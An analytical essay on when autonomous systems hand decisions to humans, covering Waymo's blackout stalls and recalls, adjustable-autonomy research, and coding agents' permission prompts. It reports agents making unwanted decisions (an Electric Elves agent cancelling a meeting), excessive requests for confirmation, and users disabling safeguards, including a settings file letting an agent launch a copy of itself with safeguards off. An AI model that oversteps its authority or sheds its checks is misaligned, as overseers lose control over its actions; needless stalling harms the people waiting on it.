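A check that is worthwhile on an ordinary day can be harmful in a blackout because the car waits longer for an answer. Suppose that crossing a dark junction without confirmation causes a crash once in 10,000 times, that a crash costs 1,000,000, and that an agent prevents four out of five crashes. Each request is worth 0.0001 × 0.8 × 1,000,000 = 80. If blocking a lane costs 20 a minute, waiting up to 30 seconds for an answer costs at most 10, so the car should ask. After half an hour of overload, the wait is 4.8 minutes and costs 96, so the car should cross without asking.

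Each request also delays the cars behind it in the queue. In the example, the agents together handle 140 requests a minute, so each one makes every later request wait 0.43 seconds longer. A request at the start of the half hour delays 4,800 others by a total of 34 minutes. At 20 a minute, that delay amounts to a loss of nearly 700, far more than the 80 the check is worth. Software that accounts only for its own car's wait will therefore keep sending requests long after they have begun to harm the fleet as a whole.

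The interruption cost c was a fixed number in the rule for handing over, but for a fleet it depends on how many other cars are sending requests at the same time. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. A company with a few dozen cars could hardly overload its agents this way, so the same checks may have been right for the early fleet but wrong for a fleet of thousands.

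### Did the cars need the help?

The cars drove on after more than 96% of the stops, but this doesn't show that they could have done so without an answer. Some may have needed an agent to point out a hazard, and others may have been waiting only for a "yes". Waymo says in its filing that without an expert's review of each stop, one cannot always tell whether the assistance was necessary. Replaying the scene without the agent's answer could help with such a review.

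Many of the cars' requests for human help appear to have been unnecessary. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* summarizes a letter in which Waymo told Senator Markey that the software resolves most requests before a human responds. In those cases the car could have managed without help, although its software may not have been able to determine this when it sent the request. Waymo also says its cars can confidently recognize inactive traffic lights in most contexts, and it responded to the blackout by making them request help less often.

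The waiting was a design choice. Unlike an insulin pump in safe basal, a car stopped in a junction is not in a safe state, because it obstructs other traffic from the first minute. It could instead wait for its answer at the kerb. If it could not reach the kerb, then once a time limit had passed it could cross slowly, as at a four-way stop, provided it could see that the junction was clear.

### Outage context and surge alerts

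Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send to humans. Waymo does not explain how the software uses this information, but a calculation with assumed figures shows why it could help. Suppose that on a normal day one traffic light in 1,000 has no power, and that the car fails to see the lit lamp of a working light once in 10,000 times. Then about 9% of the lights that look dark to the car are working and may be showing red, so it makes sense for the car to ask a human.

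In a blackout that has put out half the lights in the area, the share falls to about 0.01%. A light that looks dark is now almost certainly dark, even though the camera is no better than before. Other hazards remain, such as drivers who ignore the four-way stop. If the blackout reduces the risk of crossing without confirmation by only a factor of ten, the check in the earlier example is worth 8 instead of 80, too little to justify waiting even 30 seconds.

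However, Waymo has to unmark a region as promptly as it marks it. If the power returns and the region stays marked, the real chance that a dark-looking light is working goes back to about 9%, but the software still treats it as negligible.

The company also introduced internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about failed traffic lights. In the queue example, 100 requests would be waiting after five minutes, with a delay of 43 seconds, and an alert at that point would be early enough for Waymo to add staff or park some of the cars. Waymo told the March hearing that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but it could not say how many people it had added.

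An alert tied to traffic lights may miss a surge in requests that has another cause, such as a flood or an earthquake. A more general alert would monitor the length of the queue, whatever the requests were about.

### What the critics wanted

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called Waymo's response to the blackout an "operational management failure". He saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He thought the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the problems started.

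Waymo replied at the hearing that it did not immediately cancel trips in progress because its protocol was to bring riders safely to their destinations. The power company's estimates of when the electricity would return had also been too optimistic. An earlier suspension would have prevented new trips into the area while the queue was still short, though it would not have cleared the streets at once, since cars heading to a depot also have to cross dark junctions. Koopman's criticism therefore holds even if Waymo was right to let passengers finish their trips.

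Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup capacity for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both told Cyprus Mail that companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. The queue is a reason for such a rule, because a procedure that is safe with 50 cars can overload the staff when there are 800. But a test limited to blackouts would be too narrow, and extra agents would be useless if the mobile network failed. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and cars blocking the road.

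Smith also questions the label Level 4, which means that a car can bring itself to a safe state without a human. He writes that if a car waits in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably the better classification. Waymo's cars have no driver to take over, so under his reading the remote staff would be part of the fallback, and the company would need enough of them on duty for the hour of highest demand.

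After the blackout, the California DMV and the CPUC both said they were looking into it. The CPUC questioned Waymo as part of a wider rulemaking on robotaxis, in which a commissioner issued a proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026) in September. A state law passed in 2024 required companies to provide, by July 2026, a phone line that connects first responders to a human within 30 seconds. The law addresses the dispatcher's 53 minutes on hold, but it doesn't limit how long a car may wait for an answer.

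### When the agent gives the wrong answer

A remote agent's quick answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it illegally. Nobody was hurt.

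The car would have done better without the human, since it only had to wait until the bus withdrew its stop arms. The handover itself created the danger, which is the risk written as h0 in the rule. Markey's office takes the case as evidence against the companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice. The office also criticizes Waymo for using staff in the Philippines without US driving licences, but this agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the mistake.

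Wrongly answering "no" could have killed a child, while wrongly answering "yes" would only have kept the car waiting for a while. Waymo could therefore require a second agent to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. During a blackout, the same requirement at every junction where the traffic lights are out would double the agents' work. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) argues that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

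Software as well as remote staff caused the trouble with school buses. A month before the Austin case, Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars for a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again too early. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

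### Cars that drove on when they should have stopped

In other incidents in 2026, unlike in the blackout, Waymo's cars kept driving when they should have stopped. In April and May, six cars in Phoenix missed signs for closed ramps and drove into freeway construction zones. Seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo stopped freeway trips, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and returned to the freeways in July. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in another 11 incidents in closed lanes from 1 October to 9 November.

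On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back freeway traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Because of these incidents, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too. The DMV's new rules of April 2026, which also ended the disengagement reports, allow targeted restrictions like this one, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

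Setting the cars to request help at a lower level of doubt would not necessarily have prevented these incidents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the spring cases to the software either failing to recognize the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. If the software doesn't recognize a closure, nothing triggers a request about it. The lower threshold would have produced more requests at dark traffic lights, but would not reliably have produced one at a construction zone.

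Asking an agent for help is also less useful at high speed. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels nearly 900 metres in the 30 seconds assumed for an answer, so it has to slow down or stop before the agent can help. A recall in May concerned a similar problem with flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads could slow down without stopping even after detecting a possibly impassable lane.

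Another recall, filed on 19 November, concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the collision in May that led to it. An officer signalled a car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. The car had the information it needed but stopped following the officer's instruction. Waymo finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November.

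On the same day as the hand-signal recall, Waymo also recalled 4,488 cars over closed freeway lanes, according to Rivers. That is apparently its whole driverless fleet. At the end of November, Waymo still had no final remedy. For now, it has removed freeways from the cars' operational design domain, which keeps them out of freeway closures even if the software can't recognize one. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV will consider lifting its freeway ban once Waymo provides evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

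## Robots that calculate when to ask for help

In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars asked for confirmation and then waited, some in the middle of a junction. Researchers at the University of Southern California had the same problem 25 years earlier with software that managed their meetings. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, a system that gave each member of a research group a software agent named Friday. The agent could postpone its user's meetings, volunteer the user for presentations and order lunch.

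The first version learned from examples when to decide alone and when to ask. When it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore added a five-minute time limit, after which the agent made the decision itself. One agent then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not replied in time. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

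Scerri and his colleagues replaced the single handover with what they call a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of actions that the agent works through until a person or the agent itself decides. The agent can give the decision to somebody or take it back, and it can gain time by changing arrangements with other people, such as by postponing a meeting. One strategy is to ask the user, postpone the meeting, ask again, and finally decide alone.

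### Why a single handover can lose

To compare strategies, the agent needs to know how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon each is likely to answer, and what the delay costs. The expected value of asking somebody is then:

sum over all times t of P(answer at t) × (Q − W(t))

Here Q is the value of that person's decision and W(t) is the loss from having waited until time t. If the agent takes the decision back, its own Q replaces the person's from that moment. Postponing the meeting causes a loss of its own but reduces the loss from waiting afterwards.

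Suppose a user's decision is worth 100 points and every minute of waiting subtracts 2. With probability 0.7 the user answers after five minutes. Otherwise the user is away and answers after an hour. The agent can also postpone the meeting by an hour, which subtracts 50 points, but waiting during that hour then subtracts nothing. The table compares four strategies for a routine decision, which the agent makes fairly well, and a risky one, in which its mistakes lose many points.

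| Strategy | Agent's own decision worth 60 | Agent's own decision worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone at once | 60 | −100 |
| Ask and wait for the answer | 57 | 57 |
| Ask, then decide alone after 5 minutes | 78 | 30 |
| Ask, postpone after 5 minutes, keep waiting | 75 | 75 |

For the routine decision, asking, waiting up to five minutes and then deciding alone works better than either one-step choice. The same limit is a poor choice for the risky decision, because three times in ten the agent has to decide alone, which it does badly. In that case, postponing is worth its drawbacks. This is why a fixed time limit failed in Electric Elves, even though five minutes was sensible for many of the decisions.

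Scerri and colleagues also derive that the agent should take a decision back once the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the amount by which the human's decision is better than its own. In the example, the agent learns from five minutes of silence that the user is away, so waiting another 55 minutes will lose 110. The agent would lose 40 by making the routine decision itself and 200 by making the risky one, so it should take back the routine decision and keep waiting on the risky one.

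If the user is equally likely to answer in any minute, and each minute of waiting does the same harm, the prospects after ten minutes of silence are the same as at the start. An agent that was right to ask should then keep waiting, however long it has already waited. Taking control back makes sense when each further minute of waiting does more harm than the last, or when silence suggests that nobody will answer.

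### Six months with Electric Elves

The researchers built these calculations into a Markov decision process, a standard planning model that computes the best action for every situation from how likely and how undesirable each action's possible results are. Each meeting had 2,800 possible situations, defined by details such as the time, the user's location and earlier postponements. Location mattered because people took about five minutes on average to answer a message on their office computer, but about an hour on a handheld device.

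Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes without asking. Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated the serious mistakes of the first version. The remaining errors were mostly requests that came a few minutes earlier than necessary. However, the users included all three researchers, and nobody ran the old and new versions side by side. Some users also adapted to the software by arriving a minute or two early, in case their agent classed them as late and postponed the meeting.

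In the model's estimates, the best choice depended on the situation. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding alone had a value of 14.8, asking and waiting indefinitely −277, and asking and then deciding alone 41.9. For a large meeting with the user outside the department, asking first had the same value as deciding alone, 14.6.

As the researchers raised the penalty for postponing a meeting, the agent at first asked its user more often, then less often. When the penalty was small, a wrong postponement did little harm, so the agent could decide alone. When it was very large, the agent could be confident that it should not postpone. It needed the user most when the penalty was between these extremes. A designer who raises the penalty for an error may therefore get either more handovers or fewer.

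To check that their application was not a special case, the researchers generated random teams of 3 to 25 decision makers. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. This result depends partly on their assumption that the penalty for waiting rises exponentially, which favours taking control back. When the penalty rose very slowly, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the most capable party and wait. A full planner was also unnecessary for choosing a presenter, where the circumstances hardly changed from week to week. Three lines of code that asked and then decided alone closed the bidding within a few hours of the time the planner had chosen.

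### Asking before the difficult part

A meeting can be postponed, but a robot about to enter a difficult area has to gain time by asking for help earlier. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy* (Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2010) includes the operator's attention in the plan. Attention rises through several levels, one at a time, and the operator can take control only at the highest. The operator may also ignore a request or be too busy to respond.

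Suppose the operator's attention has to rise by three levels, and the operator grants each request with probability 0.8. If the robot starts asking three steps before a cluttered area, the operator is ready on arrival only 51% of the time (0.8³). Starting five steps before raises this to 94%, but the operator sometimes watches for two steps longer than necessary. The researchers implemented the method on a wheeled robot that had to photograph three places on a grid of 49 cells. It drove alone through the open areas and asked for help in the cluttered ones. The researchers call this a successful validation but do not compare the method with a simpler rule.

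Wray and colleagues applied a similar idea to a car that can drive itself only on some roads. The lower level of their planner handles the handover itself, which takes a few seconds or minutes. The upper level chooses the route and the roads on which the car should try to hand over control.

The lower level can't observe directly whether the driver is ready and has only noisy evidence from sensors that monitor the driver. It therefore uses a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which keeps a probability for each state the driver might be in and revises the probabilities after every observation. It also tracks the time remaining and the last message sent. At each step it can send a message or abort the handover. Its designers want it to get the driver's attention without unnecessary annoyance, so it can begin gently and become more insistent.

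Suppose the model starts with a 50% chance that the driver is attentive. An attentive driver looks up after a quiet chime 80% of the time, and a distracted one 20% of the time. If the driver looks up, the probability that the driver is attentive rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. If not, it falls to 20%, and a louder signal is probably worth the annoyance. The car could try the chime first if it had 30 seconds left, but it might have to start with the loud signal if it had only five.

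The lower level gives the upper level the probability that a handover will succeed in each situation, and the route planner treats a handover as an action that may fail. Suppose one route takes 20 minutes but includes a road where the driver must take over, while another takes 22 minutes and the car can drive all of it. If a failed handover means pulling over and losing ten minutes, the first route takes 20.5 minutes on average when handovers succeed 95% of the time. If the driver is busy and handovers succeed only 70% of the time, it takes 23 minutes on average, so the car should choose the 22-minute route and not ask the driver to take over. A car that requests a handover only when it reaches the end of the road it can handle cannot make that choice.

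Wray and colleagues tested the planner on road data from ten cities and reported that collaboration between car and human was beneficial. A test on maps can show that the planner finds good routes if its model of the driver is right, but not that drivers behave as modelled. Wray's later dissertation, *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (2019), evaluated methods for transfer of control and two other driving problems in simulation, and demonstrated them on a prototype car on public roads.

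### What a "strong" system guarantees

In *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, Zilberstein (2015) calls a situation a dead end if the system can no longer reach its goal even with human help. A Mars rover that has run out of power and can't recharge is in a dead end, but one that has stopped in safe mode with a charged battery and a working radio is still in a live state. A strong semi-autonomous system always maintains a safe state under a given model of how humans act, and any other semi-autonomous system is weak.

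The 2016 planner makes this more precise by including who is in control in every state. A state is live only if the party in control can act there. A car driving itself on a road it can't handle is not in a live state, although the same road is safe with the driver in control. A plan is strong if it guarantees that the system stays in live states, and the system is strong if its best plan is strong.

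These calculations depend largely on two assumptions, one of which is that a handover can always be aborted safely, for example by pulling over. A car stuck in a junction or an aircraft in flight can't do that.

The other assumption is that the human is capable in every state. In the driving model, the driver is always among the parties who can act. Under a similar assumption, an airliner would have been in a live state when its autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, because two trained pilots were in the cockpit. The guarantee covers the planner's model of the human, which sets h1 in the handover rule to zero whenever a handover succeeds. Zilberstein writes that a realistic model should include delays and errors, and that a strong system would have to cope with them, for instance by overriding human actions that lead to a dead end. His general definition still requires the human to respond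 eventually.

### Learning which requests are needless

All of these planners start with estimates of what the machine and the human can do. The robot in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) learns these estimates from the answers it gets. It chooses each action and how much human involvement to request for it.

| Level | What the human does | What the robot can learn |
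|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Carries out the action | How the human handles the situation |
| Verified | Approves or refuses before the robot acts | Whether the human approves |
| Supervised | Watches and can override | Whether the human intervenes |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | No human feedback |

The robot starts with cautious limits on the levels it may use. It records each approval, refusal and override, and estimates how likely each response is in a given situation. It then plans the most efficient way to finish its task, counting the human's effort as well as its own. If a higher level looks more efficient but is not yet allowed, the robot must first get permission to try it. The researchers call this gated exploration, which is meant to prevent the robot from testing dangerous actions at random.

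A robot can stop asking needlessly once it learns how likely people are to approve its requests. Suppose having a person open a door carries a penalty of 10, and asking whether the robot may open it carries a penalty of 4. If the answer is no, a person has to open the door anyway. If the probability of approval is q, the average penalty for asking is 4 + 10 × (1 − q), which is lower than the penalty for calling a person at once only if q exceeds 0.4. A robot that knows nothing about the doors might start with q = 0.5 and ask at every one. After some experience, it may find that q is close to 1 for blue doors and close to 0 for red ones. Instead of asking at each door, it then requests permission to open blue doors unsupervised and immediately calls a person to open red ones.

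In a simulated campus, the researchers gave a delivery robot doors and pedestrian crossings to deal with. The meaning of the doors' colours differed between buildings, and the robot did not know it in advance. When it repeated a single delivery, its actions were divided among the levels as follows:

| Delivery | Human acts | Robot asks for approval | Human supervises | Robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
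| At the start | 12.5% | 45.8% | 0% | 41.7% |
| After 25 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| After 100 | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 81.8% |
| After 150 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

Requests for approval fell from nearly half of all actions to none, but the human still carried out one action in eight. The robot had learned to ask for help only when it needed a person to act. Supervision rose sharply before falling to zero, so an evaluation after 25 deliveries would have shown more human involvement than at the start.

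The robot needed about 275 responses to choose the best level almost everywhere on its route. When its deliveries were random and covered the whole campus, it needed about 375 responses and 450 deliveries to reach the same standard. The researchers note that these responses came from help the robot needed anyway, so nobody had to spend extra time training it.

They also simulated a car that has to pass an obstacle by entering the oncoming lane. In its own lane, the car could stop and ask for approval. Once in the oncoming lane, it could not safely wait for an answer, so at first it could only continue under supervision or hand over the driving. After fewer than 60 responses, it chose the best level in almost 90% of situations. Because a mistake could be fatal, the researchers limited how far the car could generalise. Approval to edge out with an oncoming vehicle far away did not count as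 approval with one closer.

### When the human's feedback is wrong

Basich and colleagues prove that such a system eventually settles on the best level for each situation, but only under three conditions. The system must encounter every situation repeatedly, the human must answer consistently apart from rare mistakes, and the human must be willing to allow each step on the way to the best level. A few mistaken refusals in the first week then do no lasting harm, because later answers outweigh them.

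Consistent feedback can still look random to the robot. In one example, a robot can push doors open but can't pull them, and it can't tell the two kinds apart. If a person correctly approves only the push doors, the answers seem arbitrary to the robot, so it settles on a low level of autonomy and keeps asking at every door. It stays safe, but many of its requests are unnecessary.

In *Competence-Aware Systems* (2022), Basich, Svegliato and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no extra input from the human. When the feedback in a category is too mixed for the robot to predict the next answer, the robot looks for a detail that divides the category. For example, a person may have approved 50 of 100 requests at green doors. If the robot finds that all 50 approvals were for doors without a handle, it has two predictable categories and can stop asking in both. This works only if the robot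 can perceive the detail. A robot that can't detect black ice won't discover why people refuse to let it cross on cold mornings, though it can still obey the refusals.

A steady bias in a supervisor's feedback is harder to correct than occasional errors. The 2020 paper defines competence for the robot and human together, so the robot is only as competent as the human believes it to be. If a supervisor always refuses to let it open doors that it could open safely, the robot learns to call for help at those doors permanently. A supervisor who approves everything without looking could cause the opposite error. The robot would learn that the human never objects and request permission to act alone, which the same inattentive supervisor would then grant.

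The experiments did not test this, because they were simulated and the researchers left trials with people for later work. A practical safeguard would be to compare the feedback with the outcomes. If the robot damages one in 20 of the doors it was approved to open, its designers should stop treating approval as evidence of competence.

### Fewer and longer interventions

In another line of research, a robot learns a skill by imitating a person. The robot acts, the person corrects it, and it adds the corrections to its training data. SafeDAgger, an early method of this kind, predicts how far the robot's next action would differ from the human's and hands over control when the difference is too large. It uses the same threshold to take control back, so a robot near the limit can switch back and forth every few moments.

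LazyDAgger, which Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues published in 2021, uses one threshold for handing control to the human and a lower one for returning it to the robot. Suppose the difference between the robot's and the human's actions is 0.28, 0.32, 0.29, 0.31, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08 at successive steps. With a single threshold of 0.3, control passes to the human at the second step, back to the robot at the third, to the human again at the fourth and back at the fifth. If the human keeps control until the difference falls below 0.1, control switches only twice, at the second and seventh steps. Many industrial controllers use the same technique, called hysteresis. While the human is in control, the robot can also compare its intended action with the human's actual action, so it no longer depends on a prediction to decide when to resume.

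The human acts for longer under this rule, so counting switches alone would make it look better than it is. The researchers therefore measure the burden on the human as:

burden = number of switches × delay per switch + number of human actions

The delay is the time, measured in task steps, that a person needs to switch from other work to the robot or back. Suppose a robot with one threshold causes 20 interventions of 3 actions each, for a total of 40 switches and 60 human actions, while a robot with two thresholds causes 6 interventions of 15 actions each, for a total of 12 switches and 90 human actions.

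| Delay per switch | Burden with one threshold | Burden with two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 60 | 90 |
| 1 step | 100 | 102 |
| 5 steps | 260 | 150 |
| 20 steps | 860 | 330 |

The two policies are equal when the delay is about 1.1 steps. Longer interventions are therefore worthwhile for a supervisor who has to leave other work, but not for someone already watching with a hand on the controls. The drivers who needed 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control of a car would be far down the table.

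In three simulated control tasks, LazyDAgger reduced switches by an average of 60% compared with SafeDAgger, and the robots performed about as well. In an experiment with a real robot arm manipulating fabric, it also reduced switches by 60%, and the trained robot had a 60% higher success rate. Longer corrections may have helped the robot learn because they show it how to finish a recovery as well as begin one.

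ThriftyDAgger, a method from the same group and year, lets the supervisor set a budget for interventions. The robot asks for help when a situation is unlike its training data or when it estimates a low chance of completing the task. It sets the thresholds for both from the scores of situations it has already encountered. With a budget of 1%, a score must be among the highest 1% to trigger a request. The supervisor therefore knows roughly how many interruptions to expect, and the designer doesn't have to guess how high a novelty score should be before the robot asks for help.

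Ten people tested the method by supervising three simulated robots while playing a memory game. Compared with the next best method, the people performed 58% better in the game and the robots performed 80% better. This is direct evidence that better timing helps both the human and the machine, but the group was small and nobody could get hurt in the task.

A budget controls how often the robot asks for help, which may differ greatly from how often it needs it. If 5% of situations become dangerous and the robot keeps adjusting its thresholds to ask in only 1%, it will miss at least four out of five of the dangerous ones. In easy conditions, the same rule makes it ask about the least familiar 1% of situations even if it could handle all of them. Budgets suit training, where a missed request leads only to a failed attempt. In operation, a serious danger should be able to override the budget.

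### Statistical guarantees on when to ask

The thresholds in these methods come from scores that may be badly calibrated, so a robot reporting 90% confidence may be right much less often. Since 2023, several researchers have used conformal prediction to correct for this. The technique sets a threshold from past cases where the right answer is known, and guarantees an error rate without assuming the scores are accurate.

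*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to set a score threshold for robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes several actions and scores each one. The robot keeps every action whose score reaches the threshold. If only one remains, the robot acts on it, and otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose engineers have 99 test scenes and want the robot to keep the right action among its options at least 90% of the time. They list the score the model gave to the right action in each scene and set the threshold at the tenth lowest, say 0.2. The robot then keeps every action that scores at least 0.2. If a new scene is drawn from the same source, the score of its right action is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10%. In one of the researchers' examples,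 a robot is told to put a bowl in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the table. If the model scores them 0.40 and 0.45, the robot keeps both options and asks for help. If there is only one bowl, with a score of 0.9, it acts without asking.

This guarantee limits missed handovers but not unnecessary ones, so a robot that asked for help every time would satisfy it. With a poor model, the tenth-lowest score might be 0.02 instead of 0.2. The robot would then keep more wrong options and interrupt the person more often, although its error rate would still be within the limit.

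The 90% is also an average over all scenes. A robot that is right in 97.5% of easy scenes and 60% of difficult ones meets the target if four scenes in five are easy. The guarantee assumes that the person chooses correctly and that the right action is among the model's proposals. A single error rate also counts a spilled drink and a burned kitchen as equal errors. The cost-sensitive conformal method from 2026, which gives a break-even price for an expert's review, is one way to account for the difference.

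The threshold can also become outdated when conditions change. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025) adjust it while the robot is working. If the target is an error rate of 10%, each error widens the robot's margin of uncertainty by nine units and each correct prediction narrows it by one, so the margin is stable only when one prediction in ten is wrong. Since the robot learns whether it was right only when a person gives feedback, the method gives more weight to feedback that was unlikely to arrive. In simulation and on a robot arm, the robot detected when the person had changed how they wanted the task done. It then asked for more help than robots using earlier methods and learned the new behaviour faster. The extra requests were useful, although they would look like a failure if interruptions were simply counted. The error rate is guaranteed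 only as a long-run average, so the robot can make a series of errors before the margin has widened enough.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes using transfer-of-control strategies to decide when modern software agents should act, request information, seek authorisation or return control. The planner would need estimates of whether an action can be undone, what the agent has permission to do and whether the human is available. The paper adds that greater autonomy should not weaken the limits a user has chosen. Users of Electric Elves could already set such limits by forbidding their agents to move a meeting to lunchtime, or to decide alone in the last minutes before a meeting. Electric Elves' planner then also avoided any earlier step that might leave it with no permitted action.

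## Coding agents that ask permission for routine steps

The agents in Electric Elves asked their users about meetings, while coding agents ask about files and commands. A programmer who works with a coding agent all day may have to answer dozens or hundreds of requests.

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools on a programmer's computer. The programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug. The model replies with a request to read a file, and the software around it reads the file and passes the contents back. The model then requests the next step, such as editing the file or running a command to test the change. This loop continues until the agent finishes the task or stops for the user. Three widely used agents are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and the agent in the code editor Cursor.

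### Why an agent stops

Some coding agents stop because a rule requires approval for certain actions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code as read-only by default, so it needed the user's approval to change a file or run any command except a few safe ones, such as one that displays a file. The default changed in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions in recent versions start in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. Users can still choose Manual mode, which requires approval for most edits, commands and network use. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says auto mode is now the default on every subscription plan.

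A failed command can also stop an agent. If a test needs to download something and the agent has no network access, the test fails and the agent requests wider permission. In other cases the model is uncertain, perhaps because the task was vague, and the agent asks the user a question that no rule requires.

An airliner's autopilot disconnects because its airspeed readings disagree, but a coding agent's permission rule triggers a prompt for every action on its list, even when nothing has gone wrong. The prompt is the same whether a command deletes a temporary file or a customer database. The trigger's precision is therefore the share of listed actions that are harmful, and every improvement in the agent lowers it.

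OpenAI's figures suggest how low the precision of permission prompts can be. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company. Under manual approval, 720 of them would have interrupted the user. An automatic reviewer refused seven. If the reviewer was right every time, the prompts would have had a precision of about 1%, compared with 4.7% for the detector in the first worked example.

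A rule that makes an agent ask permission for every action on a fixed list never misses a listed action, but it can't distinguish between two uses of the same command. For example, pushing code to a team's private repository is routine, but pushing it to a public one may leak a secret.

### How often users say yes

Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a figure of 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. A plan gives them something to judge, such as whether the agent has understood the task, while a single command in the middle of a project usually doesn't.

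Many users set their agents to ask for permission less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

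Trębacz and colleagues found the same habits at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed the agent to start another copy of itself with the safeguards off. A strict rule can therefore leave users less protected than a milder one, much as plant operators may bypass a protective function that trips for no reason.

Approval habits also change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping.

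Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* interprets these figures as a deliberate change of strategy, from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in. The Decoder points out that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was explicitly to prevent damage, so a rise in interruptions doesn't show that users were catching dangerous actions.

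The comparison has other weaknesses. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to continue, and they may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

If users approve 97% of a coding agent's requests, nearly all the prompts may have been unnecessary, but the rate would be much the same if users had stopped reading them. The rate also counts every refusal equally, although one refusal in a thousand may save a week's work.

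Suppose an agent asks permission to run 1,000 commands, one of which would destroy 40 hours of work. If the user takes 15 seconds to answer each prompt, answering them all takes 4.2 hours. The user approves every harmless command.

| Chance that the user catches the harmful command | Average approval rate | Expected loss, including time spent answering |
|---|---|---|
| No prompts at all | – | 40 hours |
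| 80% | 99.92% | 12.2 hours |
| 17% | 99.98% | 37.4 hours |
| 5% | almost 100% | 42.2 hours |

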